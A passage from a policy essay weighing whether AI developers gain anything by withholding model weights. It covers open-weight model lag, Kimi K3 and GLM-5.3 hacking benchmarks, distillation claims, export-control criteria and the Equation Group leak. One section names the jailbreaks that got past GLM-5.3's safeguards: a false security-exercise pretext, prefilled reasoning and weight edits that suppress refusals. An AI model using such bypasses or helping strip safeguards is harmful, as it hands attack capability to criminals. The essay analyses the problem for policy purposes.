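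UK AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because they come from a smaller set of tests. When a model stalls partway through an attack, the results also do not show whether it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep to a long plan. The institute made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so the results may slightly understate their ability. More importantly, the closed models the Chinese ones matched dated from February or earlier. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability the institute had seen, and it warns that its figures do not predict whether open models will repeat them.

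By October the estimate was at the upper end of the range. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page reports that Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 scores highest among open-weight models on an index of hacking ability, matching the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. This does not necessarily mean that the gap has widened since July, because the two institutes use different tests.

| What the tests measure | Tester and date | Lag of the best open-weight models |
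|---|---|---|
| General ability, averaged over many benchmarks | Epoch AI, May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| Short hacking tasks | UK AISI, July 2026 | 4 to 5 months |
| Attacks on simulated networks | UK AISI, July 2026 | Just under 7 months for GLM-5.2, more for V4-Pro |
| Hacking ability, combined index | Epoch AI, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

In the earlier example, if others lag by six or seven months, publishing a leading model on day one would give everyone except the thief the model's hacking skills about half a year early.

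When an open-weight model catches up with a closed one, it may also be cheaper to use. At advertised prices, one long attempt on a simulated network cost UK AISI roughly $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, compared with an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. Price affects how many people will use a capability, which the lag doesn't measure.

### Kimi K3

For a few days in July 2026, the lag seemed to have disappeared. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on the 16th and published its weights on the 27th. The model had 2.8 trillion weights, more than any earlier open model. Fortune (2026) called it a "Mythos-level model months ahead of schedule". Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* reports that in May Dario Amodei had put China six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous hacking capabilities. It presents K3, which came ten weeks later, as a sign of how fast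 an American lead can shrink.

Moonshot itself claimed less, saying in a statement quoted by CyberScoop that K3's overall performance still trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Amodei had also been talking about hacking, while the comparisons that impressed Axios mostly covered other things.

A week after the launch, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), released tests that covered only hacking. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) relies mainly on ExploitBench, a benchmark built on 41 real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs embedded in web pages. The model receives a flaw and has to turn it into a working attack. It earns credit for each stage it reaches, from crashing the browser to running arbitrary code on the victim's machine.

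K3 did not reach the final stage on any of the 41 flaws, while the best American models reached it on 20 on average. In the simulated network attack, K3 got to step 17 of 32 on average and the best American models got to step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models completed it six or seven times. The evaluators call the results preliminary, and the way Moonshot hosted K3 limited which tests they could run, but the difference between 0 and 20 flaws is hard to attribute to chance.

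The comparison tested the American models with their safeguards switched off, so its figures show what the models could do for a thief, or for anyone who downloaded the weights if the developer published them, rather than for a paying customer. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

Publication did not let everyone run K3 either. Storing its weights takes 35 of the H100 chips described earlier, or 18 at reduced quality, which is still more than two standard servers hold. Even Moonshot had to stop accepting new users within days because it lacked the computing capacity, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*.

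### Why an average can mislead

If the average lag is four months, there may be no lag in one skill and a year's lag in another. General indexes measure mathematics, coding and factual knowledge, so a model can score well on them without being able to break into computer systems. K3 was close to the leading models on such measures but far behind them at writing exploits.

An open-weight model can also nearly match a leading closed model on a particular test. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes OpenAI's tests of its open-weight gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. On a test of practical laboratory knowledge relevant to biological weapons, it came within 1.2 percentage points of the company's leading closed model, and two Chinese open-weight models did about as well. On that test, at that time, the claim that "they have it anyway" would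 have been nearly right, even though open models trailed by months on average.

Even within hacking, how soon others would have a comparable model depends on the task. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that the security firms Graphistry and Semgrep found GLM-5.2 on a par with leading American models at investigating attacks and discovering flaws. CAISI judged the same model significantly less capable than the strongest closed models. Both findings can be correct, because discovering a flaw and building a reliable attack on it are different tasks.

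Partial scores can also make a model look closer to the leaders than it is. K3 scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, while the leading American models averaged 76 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3 earned all of its credit for intermediate stages, and an attacker who needs to take over a machine gains nothing from a program that only crashes it.

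A developer thinking of publishing a model because an equally capable one is available needs to compare the two on whatever makes the model dangerous. It also needs to compare them as an attacker would use them, with the safeguards removed and some effort spent on getting the best out of each.

### Was Kimi K3 distilled?

Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, offered an explanation for K3's rapid progress that did not involve stolen weights. In a social media post described in The Next Web's *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic’s Fable to build Kimi K3*, he said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable and gained access to restricted Nvidia chips in Thailand. According to The Insider, he cited US government information and described an internal platform that let Moonshot switch between several ways of accessing American services to avoid detection.

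Moonshot denied the accusation, and so did China's Ministry of Commerce. In a statement translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the ministry flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models, but also argued that distillation was common practice in both countries. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers objected to the lack of evidence and that some pointed to K3's technical innovations. *Open vs. closed* (GZERO Media, 2026) reports that others doubted the charge was technically plausible.

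Some public evidence supports the American side. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the safety organisation Redwood Research, analysed K3's answers statistically and found that in a significant share of them it identified itself as Claude, Anthropic's model. This would be expected of a distilled model, but Claude's answers also circulate widely on the web, where a developer can collect them unintentionally. In February, Anthropic accused Moonshot of using fake accounts for more than 3.4 million exchanges with Claude, but Anthropic is an interested party and made the accusation five months before K3 appeared. Together, the two pieces of evidence make some distillation likely, but they do not show how much of K3's ability came from it or that Fable was the source.

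The Decoder connects the accusation with the hacking results. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for help with attacks, so a collection of Claude's answers would contain plenty of programming but very little exploit writing. A model trained on it would be strong in general but weak at exploits, as K3 is. This explanation fits, but Moonshot may instead have put little effort into exploits, or exploits may be harder to learn than ordinary programming. CAISI's measurements show Chinese models trailing American ones at hacking since early 2025, long before Fable could have been the source.

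If The Decoder is right, distillation is a poor substitute for theft when it comes to the abilities that make release dangerous. The filters on a closed service would have kept the exploit skills out of the copy, whereas stolen weights would have contained them. Developers could then also lengthen the lag by policing their accounts, which would not work if Moonshot built K3 on its own.

Anyone with enough chips could run K3 from 27 July 2026, regardless of how Moonshot obtained its capabilities. An American developer whose model was no better than K3 at anything dangerous therefore had little left to protect by withholding it. A developer whose model could write the exploits that K3 could not still had something to protect.

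### What a few months buy

Even if everyone eventually gets a model's hacking capability, a delay can prevent some of the harm rather than only postpone it. A model that finds software flaws is as useful to maintainers as to attackers, and once maintainers have fixed a flaw and users have installed the fix, a later model can no longer exploit it. UK AISI describes the open-closed lag as "preparation time" for defenders with access to the best closed models.

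This is the reasoning behind the staged releases of 2026. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of its hacking skills and gave restricted access through Project Glasswing. OpenAI's Daybreak programme also gives vetted defenders access first. Fortune reports that the US government initially told OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to selected partners. It also temporarily placed export controls on Mythos and Fable after Amazon researchers got past Fable's safeguards and exposed the hacking abilities of the underlying Mythos model, according to Fortune. Z.ai, an open-weight developer, launched GLM-5.3 but delayed publishing its weights to complete safety work, according to Abdullahi in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

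In the earlier example, defenders who receive the model on day one have a month before the state steals it and four months before anyone else can download an equally capable model. If the developer publishes on day one, the defenders have no head start. The value of a head start depends on how many serious flaws the defenders repair, and how many users install the repairs, before the attackers catch up. A count of flaws found would overstate the benefit, since attackers can still exploit flaws that are known but unrepaired.

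The last step, getting the fix to users, can leave time for an attack. In October 2026, Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. Each attack needed only one click from the victim. This suggests that an attacker does not need a model good enough to find a flaw if the fix reveals where it is. Defenders with a better closed model may therefore reveal flaws to attackers with a weaker open one, unless they deliver each fix sooner after writing it.

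Many organisations cannot move that fast. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Papadatos, arguing against open release, observes that a ransomware crew can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. His observation is also a reason not to expect much from a short delay. Four months may be plenty for a browser maker with automatic updates but hardly any time for a hospital whose scanners run old software. Still, the hospital would be even worse off if attackers got the model four months sooner.

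Another doubt is whether people will use the time at all. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an essay whose author is neutral on banning open weights, says closed models are about six months ahead. It argues that if closed models turn out to be safe and open ones dangerous, the safe ones will have those six months to warn people and help them prepare. But the essay is pessimistic about politics, observing that the public hates preparing for threats and loves reacting to them afterwards. On that view, software companies might use the six months well, because they can act without a vote, while legislatures would mostly wait for the first disaster.

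Theft ends the defenders' head start completely only if the thief takes the weights at once and then publishes them. Supporters of the theft argument can still point out that a state that steals the model in month one can start attacking flaws the defenders have not reached, which cuts the head start against that state from four months to one. But the defenders keep the other three months against everyone who cannot steal the model, and each repair they deliver in that time also protects against the state.

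### A standard of proof

People often claim that others already have something, or soon will, without saying what would count as evidence. American export law has a test for such claims. An exporter who wants to sell a controlled item abroad can argue that the control is pointless because the buyer's country can get an equivalent elsewhere. The law calls this "foreign availability", and *Part 768*, a regulation of the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), sets out what the exporter has to show.

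The regulation covers goods, software and technology that the United States controls for reasons of national security. Parts of it are plainly old, and its list of "controlled countries" still includes Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania. Whatever its legal bearing on AI models, it is a careful attempt to say when "they have it anyway" is true, and it has four criteria:

1. The item is available in fact, meaning that the country produces it or can obtain it from a third country.
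2. It comes from a source outside the United States.
3. There is enough of it to make the American control ineffective. For a controlled country, that means enough to meet its military needs.
4. It is of comparable quality, which covers function, performance and any other attribute relevant to the purpose of the control.

These criteria lead to different conclusions about the two versions of the "anyway" claim. Suppose the control is meant to keep strong hacking skills from a rival state.

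| Criterion | "A state can steal the weights" | "Kimi K3 is already public" |
|---|---|---|
| Available in fact | Not until a theft has happened | Yes, since 27 July 2026 |
| Source outside the United States | Doubtful, since the thief is foreign but the model is American | Yes, even if Moonshot distilled American models |
| Sufficient quantity | Perhaps, since a military needs few copies and moderate computing power | Yes for copies, though running them takes many chips |
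| Comparable quality | Yes, because the copy is exact | No, because K3 cannot write the most serious exploits |

The theft claim is strongest on quality and weakest on availability, because being able to steal a model is not the same as having it. BIS requires evidence that is at least credible, such as foreign manufacturers' catalogues, photographs or sworn eyewitness statements. Its *Supplement No. 1 to Part 768* adds that a single example is usually not enough to meet a criterion. An advocate would have a good case if they could show that a foreign intelligence service was running a particular model, but a laboratory's poor security shows only that such a case might exist one day.

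When a rival model is public, its availability is easy to show, but its quality is harder to establish. The regulation ties quality to the purpose of the control, so K3's good programming scores would not help an exporter whose American model had been restricted for its ability to write exploits. Those scores would help a great deal if the American model had no dangerous skill that K3 lacked.

The test also works country by country. If an exporter wins an appeal against a licence refusal, the approval covers only the items, countries and quantities in the claim. By this logic, proof that China had stolen a model would be a reason to stop withholding it from China, but not to supply it to North Korea, let alone to private individuals everywhere, as publishing the weights would do.

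The current procedure is too slow for AI models. The Secretary of Commerce has four months to decide on an exporter's claim, which is as long as the average lag Epoch reports, so a claim that was false when filed could be true by the time the Secretary rules. A developer can test a rival's public model in days and would not need to wait for a ruling.

Even when a claim proves foreign availability, the President can keep the control in place on finding that lifting it would harm national security. The regulation then requires the President to negotiate with the supplying countries' governments to cut off the foreign supply. Negotiation comes too late for a model like K3, whose weights anyone has been able to download, but the developer of a model that spies might steal can still try to cut off the supply by guarding the weights better.

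## Criminals, terrorists and weaker states

Very few people or governments could steal a well-guarded model, but anyone can download a published one. In the first invented example above, actors other than the top-tier state accounted for 18 of the 28 units of harm that publication added. The theft argument therefore works only if these actors are fairly harmless or would get the model some other way.

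### Why a thief keeps quiet

Lennart Heim replied to Zuckerberg in July 2024, and thezvi quotes the reply at length. Heim thought publishing Llama 3.1 405B was beneficial and disagreed only with the reasoning about theft. He wrote that a thief hides a stolen technology partly to keep a way back in, whereas publication gives it to everyone. He also asked, "And what about threat actors other than states?"

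A spy service that has stolen one model will want to steal its successor too, so there is good reason to expect it to keep the theft secret and let few others use the copy. Each additional user makes it more likely that the developer will learn of the theft and fix the security flaw that allowed it.

Motives also differ. Intelligence services mostly want information, and they lose their source if the victim notices them. A ransomware gang has to announce itself to collect its money, and a terrorist group wants an audience. A weaker state may be short of cash and have little to lose from exposure. The same tool can therefore do a different kind of harm when another group gets it, even a less skilled one.

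### The Equation Group's tools

Between 2016 and 2017, hacking tools from a single American source ended up first with a foreign group known as Buckeye and then with the public. The tools were made by the Equation Group, which CBS News explains is security companies' name for the US National Security Agency (NSA). SecurityWeek's *Chinese Hackers Used NSA Tool a Year Before Shadow Brokers Leak* notes that researchers have linked Buckeye to China's Ministry of State Security. Symantec, the security company that discovered Buckeye's activity, does not name countries in its reports.

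An unidentified group calling itself the Shadow Brokers released the Equation Group's tools to the public. It began posting samples in August 2016 and offered the whole collection to the highest bidder. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity team of the European Union's institutions, dates the main release to 14 April 2017. According to Symantec's 2019 account, *Buckeye*, the Buckeye group had used Equation Group tools by 31 March 2016, more than a year before the main release.

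Buckeye and the public had overlapping but different sets of tools. An exploit is a program that uses a software flaw to break into a computer, and a backdoor lets the intruder keep control afterwards.

| Tool | Function | Buckeye, from March 2016 | Public, from April 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoublePulsar | Backdoor | Yes, apparently a newer version | Yes |
| Bemstour | Custom exploit combining two Windows flaws | Yes | Not in the leak |
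| EternalRomance and EternalSynergy | Exploits sharing one of Bemstour's two flaws | No sign of them | Yes |
| EternalBlue | Exploit for Windows | No sign of it | Yes |
| FuzzBunch | Framework for managing the other tools | Never used it | Yes |

Since Buckeye never used FuzzBunch, Symantec infers that it had obtained only a limited number of the Equation Group's tools.

Before the leak, Symantec saw Buckeye use its tools against a target in Hong Kong and, an hour later, an educational institution in Belgium. That September, Buckeye used them against another educational institution in Hong Kong. In mid-2017, after the leak, attackers used the same tools in Luxembourg, the Philippines and Vietnam. The intruders wanted a lasting presence on their victims' networks, and Symantec thinks they were most likely stealing information. It found no sign of attacks on American targets. Eric Chien, a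 security director at the company, told CBS News he was surprised that the group had used the tools for two years without anyone noticing.

The public release had much more visible results. Many attackers rushed to use the tools, according to Symantec. In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware spread with the help of EternalBlue, and the NotPetya attack followed within months. Axios' *China-linked group used NSA hacking tools before they leaked* (2019) reports that both attacks used leaked tools and caused billions of dollars in damage.

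The American and British governments later blamed North Korea for WannaCry and the Russian military for NotPetya. The best-known users of the leaked tools were therefore states rather than amateurs, but neither was the state linked to Buckeye. One rival state already had the tools in 2016, but that would have been a poor guide to what others would do with them in 2017.

The figures cannot show that publication did more harm overall. Symantec could report only the Buckeye attacks it found, and stolen secrets can do a country serious harm that nobody measures in money. Symantec also did not see Buckeye use WannaCry's main exploit, so the case does not compare the same exploit before and after it became public.

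In March 2017, the month before the main release, Microsoft issued an update that fixed the flaw behind EternalBlue and the one shared by Bemstour, EternalRomance and EternalSynergy. When Buckeye attacked in 2016, no fix existed for either of the flaws that Bemstour used, so Buckeye had the stronger weapon. WannaCry's creators had a weaker one that worked only on machines without the update, yet it still did damage across the world.

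Secrecy also had a downside. The leak did not include the other flaw that Bemstour exploited, and Microsoft did not fix it until March 2019, six months after Symantec reported it to the company. If someone had published Bemstour in 2016, Microsoft could have fixed that flaw years sooner.

### Where the comparison with AI models fails

An exploit works against particular flaws, so a software company can make it useless with an update. A published model that can find flaws and write exploits would remain useful to attackers after any update, because they could use it on other software. Such a model would therefore do more lasting harm than the Equation Group's leaked tools. It would also do more good, because maintainers could use it to search their own code for flaws, whereas they could learn only about particular flaws from the leaked tools.

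The leaked tools were also easier to use. They were already designed and tested for breaking into computers, and they ran on ordinary machines. A large model needs expensive hardware and, at least for difficult attacks, someone who can direct it and recognise a useful result.

Buckeye may not have stolen anything from the NSA's own machines. Symantec does not know how Buckeye got the tools, but thinks the evidence best fits the theory that it recorded the network traffic of an Equation Group attack and built its own version from what it found. That is closer to distillation than to the theft of weights. It may also explain why Buckeye had so few of the tools, whereas a state that copied a model's weights would have the entire model.

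### GLM-5.3

The most relevant recent evidence on AI models themselves concerns GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August 2026. At the end of September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the model's weak safeguards significantly increase the hacking capabilities available to malicious actors. They acknowledge that defenders can also benefit from it. They work for Anthropic, which sells competing closed models.

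*Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) gives the main results of a comparison between GLM-5.3 and Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's restricted model. On ExploitBench, the Chrome benchmark on which Kimi K3 had completed no attacks, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On 100 tasks from an Anthropic benchmark, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4 and Mythos Preview in 6, while the previous GLM model did so in none.

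Anthropic's staff also worked alongside the model. In one session, GLM-5.3 found several unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into an attack that could read any file on a visitor's computer. A smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, turned two known flaws into a working attack in eight hours for $20.40, with 20 minutes of human attention. The people helping were security researchers, so the tests show how much effort a model can save an expert, but not what a beginner could achieve. A gang with one competent member may benefit in the same way as the researchers did.

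Other testers also rate GLM-5.3 highly, though most place it further behind the best closed models. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* describes an assessment by the security research firm Irregular that required the model to carry out attacks with many dependent steps.

| Test | GLM-5.3 | Closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, complete exploits on ExploitBench | 50 of 410 attempts | 56 of 410 for Mythos Preview |
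| Anthropic, full control of a program | 4 of 100 tasks | 6 of 100 for Mythos Preview |
| Z.ai, ExploitBench score with credit for partial progress | 54.4% | 78.0% for Mythos 5 |
| Irregular, attacks with many steps | 3 of 13 scenarios | 9 of 10 for GPT-6 Astra, on a different set |

Much of the disagreement comes from which closed model GLM-5.3 is compared with. Mythos Preview dates from April, and closed models have improved since. Fifty successes in 410 attempts is about 5 in 41, while the best American models in the July tests of Kimi K3 completed attacks on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. If the two sets of tests are comparable, GLM-5.3 had caught up with the best model of the spring but was far behind those of the summer. CAISI put the gap at around four months, according to The Straits Times.

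Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* reports that code GLM-5.3 remembered from training contributed to roughly 80 per cent of the successful bug-finding runs that Irregular examined. In those runs the model may have recalled a known flaw instead of discovering it, and recall does not help with new software. Recall does not explain the browser attack, however, which used flaws nobody had reported.

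*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, suggests that the alarm about open-weight models may exceed the threat, citing Kimi K3's failure on all 41 flaws in a benchmark. This was a fair point in July, but it is much weaker after GLM-5.3's results on the same benchmark, which shows how quickly a reassuring test result can become outdated.

### How well the safeguards held

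Fasano and colleagues report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. ITmedia's *「AIで攻撃」が現実味を増す中で 「GLM-5.3」が示したオープンウエートモデルの危うさ*, a Japanese account of the tests, warns that this range is easy to misread. A false cover story about a security exercise worked 64 per cent of the time, and supplying part of the model's reasoning in advance worked 92 per cent. The 100 per cent figure applies only to a copy whose weights the researchers had altered to suppress refusals.

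Altering the weights took about 2,200 hours of chip time and cost about $4,400. Afterwards the model refused between 2 and 12 per cent of harmful requests on three standard tests. It did as well as the original on science questions and only a few per cent worse on some hacking tests.

Anthropic says the same attacks failed against its own safeguarded Claude models. The comparison favors Anthropic, but it is a fair one for a criminal who is choosing between a Claude account and a downloaded model. It would not apply to a state that had stolen Claude's weights, since the state could alter them too.

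Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* questions Anthropic's motives, noting that the company was considering a stock market flotation and had released new models within days of calling for slower development. It also describes the result as unsurprising, because altered versions of open-weight models are common on Hugging Face. If so, a criminal may be able to download one instead of paying the $4,400.

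Two other sources support Anthropic's finding about safeguards. GLM-5.3 refused none of the attacks in Irregular's tests. CAISI (2026) had found in July that the safeguards of its predecessor, GLM-5.2, allowed the model to help develop exploits.

To limit the danger, Z.ai promised to screen risky requests, monitor the model's work, train it to reject malicious tasks, and reserve the most sensitive functions for verified users, according to CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*. Screening and monitoring work on Z.ai's own service but not on copies that other people run. In Z.ai's joint framework with Concordia AI, Tse and colleagues argue that a given dangerous capability is more likely to lead to misuse in an open-weight model, and that developers should therefore set stricter limits before releasing one.

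There is less evidence of actual crimes involving these models than of what the models can do. In June 2026 Axios saw screenshots of hacker forums where users discussed GLM-5.2, and some had got the model to explain how to get around its own restrictions. The posts show interest but don't document attacks. Criminals can also use closed models. Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, quoted by thezvi, said in 2024 that most known attacks involving AI had used GPT-4, because attackers want the best model available. He expected open models to become more attractive as they improved, and thought the biggest difference was that the developer of a closed model can shut down abusive accounts.

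### Machines, money and skill

Tom's Hardware also objects that running an altered GLM-5.3 at a useful speed takes an enormous amount of computing power. Attackers can rent the machines, though, which weakens the objection. Altering the model took 2,200 chip-hours and cost $4,400, or $2 per chip-hour. Kimi K3, one of the largest open-weight models, needs 18 H100 chips to run at reduced quality, which means renting three eight-chip servers. At that rate, the servers would cost $48 an hour, or $384 for an eight-hour job.

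Actual prices vary, and someone has to set up the servers and avoid raising the cloud company's suspicions. Even so, an established ransomware gang could afford many such jobs. The expense would deter a lone teenager and stop anyone without a large budget from running thousands of attacks at once. Smaller models cost less to run. The $20.40 attack used one, although that price was for Z.ai's own service, not a private copy.

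Attackers need more than money and computing time. Zhang proposes describing them by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, finances, and how long they can persist. A model can make up for missing knowledge and some missing technical skill, but it can do little for a group that has no money, lacks a place to work, or falls apart after a month.

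For hacking, that is often enough, because the work happens on computers and a model can do much of it. A biological weapon also takes a laboratory, the right materials and people who can handle them, so a terrorist group with a good model would still have most of the work to do. But the gap in knowledge may be closing. According to Zhang, the best open and closed models scored within five percentage points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts on the laboratory-knowledge test it used in August 2025. The test measures knowledge, not the ability to build a weapon, and it does not show how many groups lack only advice.

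A weaker state may have laboratories, engineers and enough money for a few servers, but no intelligence service capable of stealing the weights from a leading AI company. Zhang notes that in February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. The weights of Opus 4.6 are not public, so Anthropic can refuse such a government an account or close one it discovers. In July CAISI found that the open-weight GLM-5.2, released the month before, had matched Opus 4.6 at hacking. The hacking tests do not show whether GLM-5.2 also matched it in biology, but an open-weight model that did would be available to every such programme at once.

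Advocates of the theft argument usually have China in mind. Their neglect of other actors is hardest to defend in the case of weaker states. A state with similar ambitions but fewer spies would gain far more than China from being able to download the model, because it has the staff to use it but little chance of stealing it.

### If the thief passes it on

Thezvi reasonably doubts that thieves would keep a stolen model to themselves. A spy might sell a copy, a disgruntled official might post one online, or a second thief might steal one from the first.

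The history of the Equation Group's tools partly supports this worry. The Shadow Brokers tried to sell the tools they had, then published them. Buckeye may also have passed its copies to an associated group. Symantec suggests this because Buckeye disappeared in mid-2017, but its exploit and backdoor were used with different malicious software until at least September 2018. Buckeye may instead have kept using them itself while disguising its identity. The public leak probably did not come from Buckeye, since the Shadow Brokers published tools that Buckeye seems never to have had.

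Model weights have leaked as well. In 2023 Meta offered the first Llama model only to approved researchers, and someone soon posted the weights on the message board 4chan. Thezvi considers that leak the inevitable result of Meta's release strategy. Because Meta shared the file with many outside researchers, the leak is weak evidence about how well an intelligence service could guard a valuable secret, but it does show that one careless or willing person is enough to cause a leak.

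How much this helps the theft argument depends on how likely a leak is after a theft. In the first invented example, the state had a 0.9 chance of stealing the model and everyone else had a 0.1 chance of getting it by other means. Let *q* be the chance that the thief's copy then reaches everyone else. If the routes are independent:

*everyone else's chance of access = 1 − (1 − 0.1) × (1 − 0.9q)*

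| Chance of a leak after theft (q) | Everyone else's chance if the developer withholds | Harm from everyone else that publication adds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 18 |
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 9.9 |
| 0.9 | 0.83 | 3.4 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 2 |

A 50% chance of a leak cuts the harm that publication adds through these actors by nearly half. A leak would have to be almost certain, however, for publication to add almost no harm. The calculation also treats every leak as a full publication, but a secret sale might give the model to only one gang.

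Leaks also take time. Buckeye was using its tools for more than a year before the main public release. AISI puts open-weight models four to seven months behind at hacking, so a stolen AI model that leaked after a year would probably add little to what anyone could already download. Only a quick leak would make the developer's secrecy pointless. A criminal looking for a buyer might cause one, but a state that wants to steal the next model has a strong reason to prevent it.

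### Whether large actors can check small ones

Zuckerberg expected governments and large institutions to use their greater computing power to hold smaller bad actors in check. He gave Meta's defence of its social networks as an example.

This argument has some merit for hacking. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws, and each run of a model has a 5 per cent chance of finding any given one. An attacker who can do ten runs has a 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent, chance of finding a given flaw. A defender with ten times the computing power can do 100 runs, which raises the chance to more than 99 per cent. On average, the attacker finds about 400 flaws, and the defender misses only two or three of those. The numbers are invented and real runs are not independent, but a large software company plainly can search its own code more thoroughly than a gang can.

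The defender still has to search for the flaws first, write the repairs and get people to install them. A customer who never updates the program remains exposed to all 400 flaws the attacker has found. This problem contributed to the damage from WannaCry. Microsoft had far more resources than anyone likely to attack its customers and had issued the fix two months earlier, but the fix protected only the people who installed it.

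Another objection, from Thezvi, is that Meta can protect its networks because it has better tools than its attackers, and would lose that advantage if everyone had the same model. Zuckerberg gives no reason to think that more computing power alone will be decisive. In the example above, a defender with the same computing power as the attacker but a better model could also find more flaws, and a defender with both advantages would be safer still. Publishing the weights leaves large defenders with only the advantage in computing power. Zhang cites early polling of experts that suggests AI may favour attackers in the short term, though expert opinion cannot settle the matter.

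A powerful government can also threaten a weaker state with sanctions or retaliation. It does not need an open-weight model to do this, but it does need to know who attacked. Tse and colleagues warn that a developer cannot trace misuse of published weights to a particular user, which removes one source of evidence.

Zuckerberg's answer works much less well for biological weapons. A government with a thousand times a terrorist group's computing power might design a vaccine sooner, but it would still have to test, manufacture and distribute it while people fell ill. More promising checks come earlier, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, controlling access to dangerous samples, and ordinary police work. Governments can strengthen these whether or not the public has the weights. No single institution can protect everyone from a pathogen the way Meta can protect its own networks, and Thezvi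 notes that Zuckerberg's letter does not explain how his reasoning would apply to threats without a clear defender.

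## What publication does to a remaining lead

A state that has stolen a model can still gain when the developer publishes it, because the state's companies and universities then get weights that only its spies had before. If the developer's country is ahead in AI, publication may therefore shorten its lead even if every theft succeeds. The size of this effect depends on what the lead consists of.

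### The parts of a lead

A country that leads in AI has better models today and the means to make better ones next year: training methods, data, chips, skilled staff, and customers whose payments finance the next model. Someone who steals or downloads the weights gets them in full, but gets at most part of those means.

| Part of the lead | What one theft gives the rival country | What publication gives it |
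|---|---|---|
| Current weights | One exact copy, which a few people use in secret | The same copy for every firm and university, usually with instructions |
| Training methods | Little from the weights, perhaps more from other stolen files | Whatever the developer chooses to describe |
| Training data | Nothing, unless the thief takes the data too | Usually nothing |
| Computing hardware | Nothing | Nothing, though firms can skip the most general stage of training |
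| Skilled staff | A few specialists learn to run the model | Engineers across the country learn to run and adapt it |
| Customers | Almost none, because a firm can hardly sell a stolen model openly | Products that firms can lawfully sell at home and abroad |

A copied model is out of date within months, whether it was stolen or published, so a rival that relies on theft to keep up has to steal each new model as well. Suppose a developer finishes three models in a year and spies have a 0.8 chance of stealing any one of them. If the attempts are independent, the chance of getting all three is 0.8³, or about 0.5. If the developer publishes all three, the chance is 1. Publishing only one helps the rival much less than publishing each new model, because the rival soon needs the next one.

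A dispute over the Chinese start-up 01.AI helps distinguish the weights from the other parts. In November 2023 its model Yi-34B topped a ranking of open models. The Japan Times (2024), reprinting a New York Times report, said that some of the model's technology came from Meta's Llama and that 01.AI had trained Meta's system with new data. EleutherAI, a research group that publishes its own models, replied that this was a misreading. 01.AI had used the same architecture as Llama 2, but almost every large language model has a similar one, and Meta had assembled Llama 2's from techniques that others had already published.

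According to EleutherAI, models differ mainly because of their training data, and Meta disclosed almost nothing useful about the data for Llama 2. Meta also kept its training code and infrastructure private. 01.AI had to collect its own English and Chinese text and build its own training system, and it needed engineers who could run large computing clusters. EleutherAI concludes that other teams were no more able to develop a competitor for free after Llama 2 was published than before.

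That is fair for a company training a model from scratch, but a company can also continue training from the published weights. The American firm Cursor built its programming model Composer 2 this way in March 2026, starting from Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports Cursor's statement that the Kimi base accounted for about a quarter of the computing power behind the final model. Cursor therefore avoided about a quarter of the computing bill. It also didn't have to collect the data for that first stage or employ the people to run it, which may have saved it more.

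Cursor did not mention Kimi at the launch. VentureBeat reports that within hours a developer intercepted the product's network traffic and found a model name that included "kimi". Cursor could admit using Kimi and keep selling the product because Moonshot had published the weights. A company caught selling a product built on stolen weights would face lawsuits and probably sanctions.

Publication also lets far more people work on a model than an intelligence agency could assign to it. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) analyses 189 official American and Chinese releases from a public leaderboard and 1,792 versions that other people derived from such models. Many such versions are probably trivial, but even a few useful ones would help a rival's industry.

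### Chinese use of Llama

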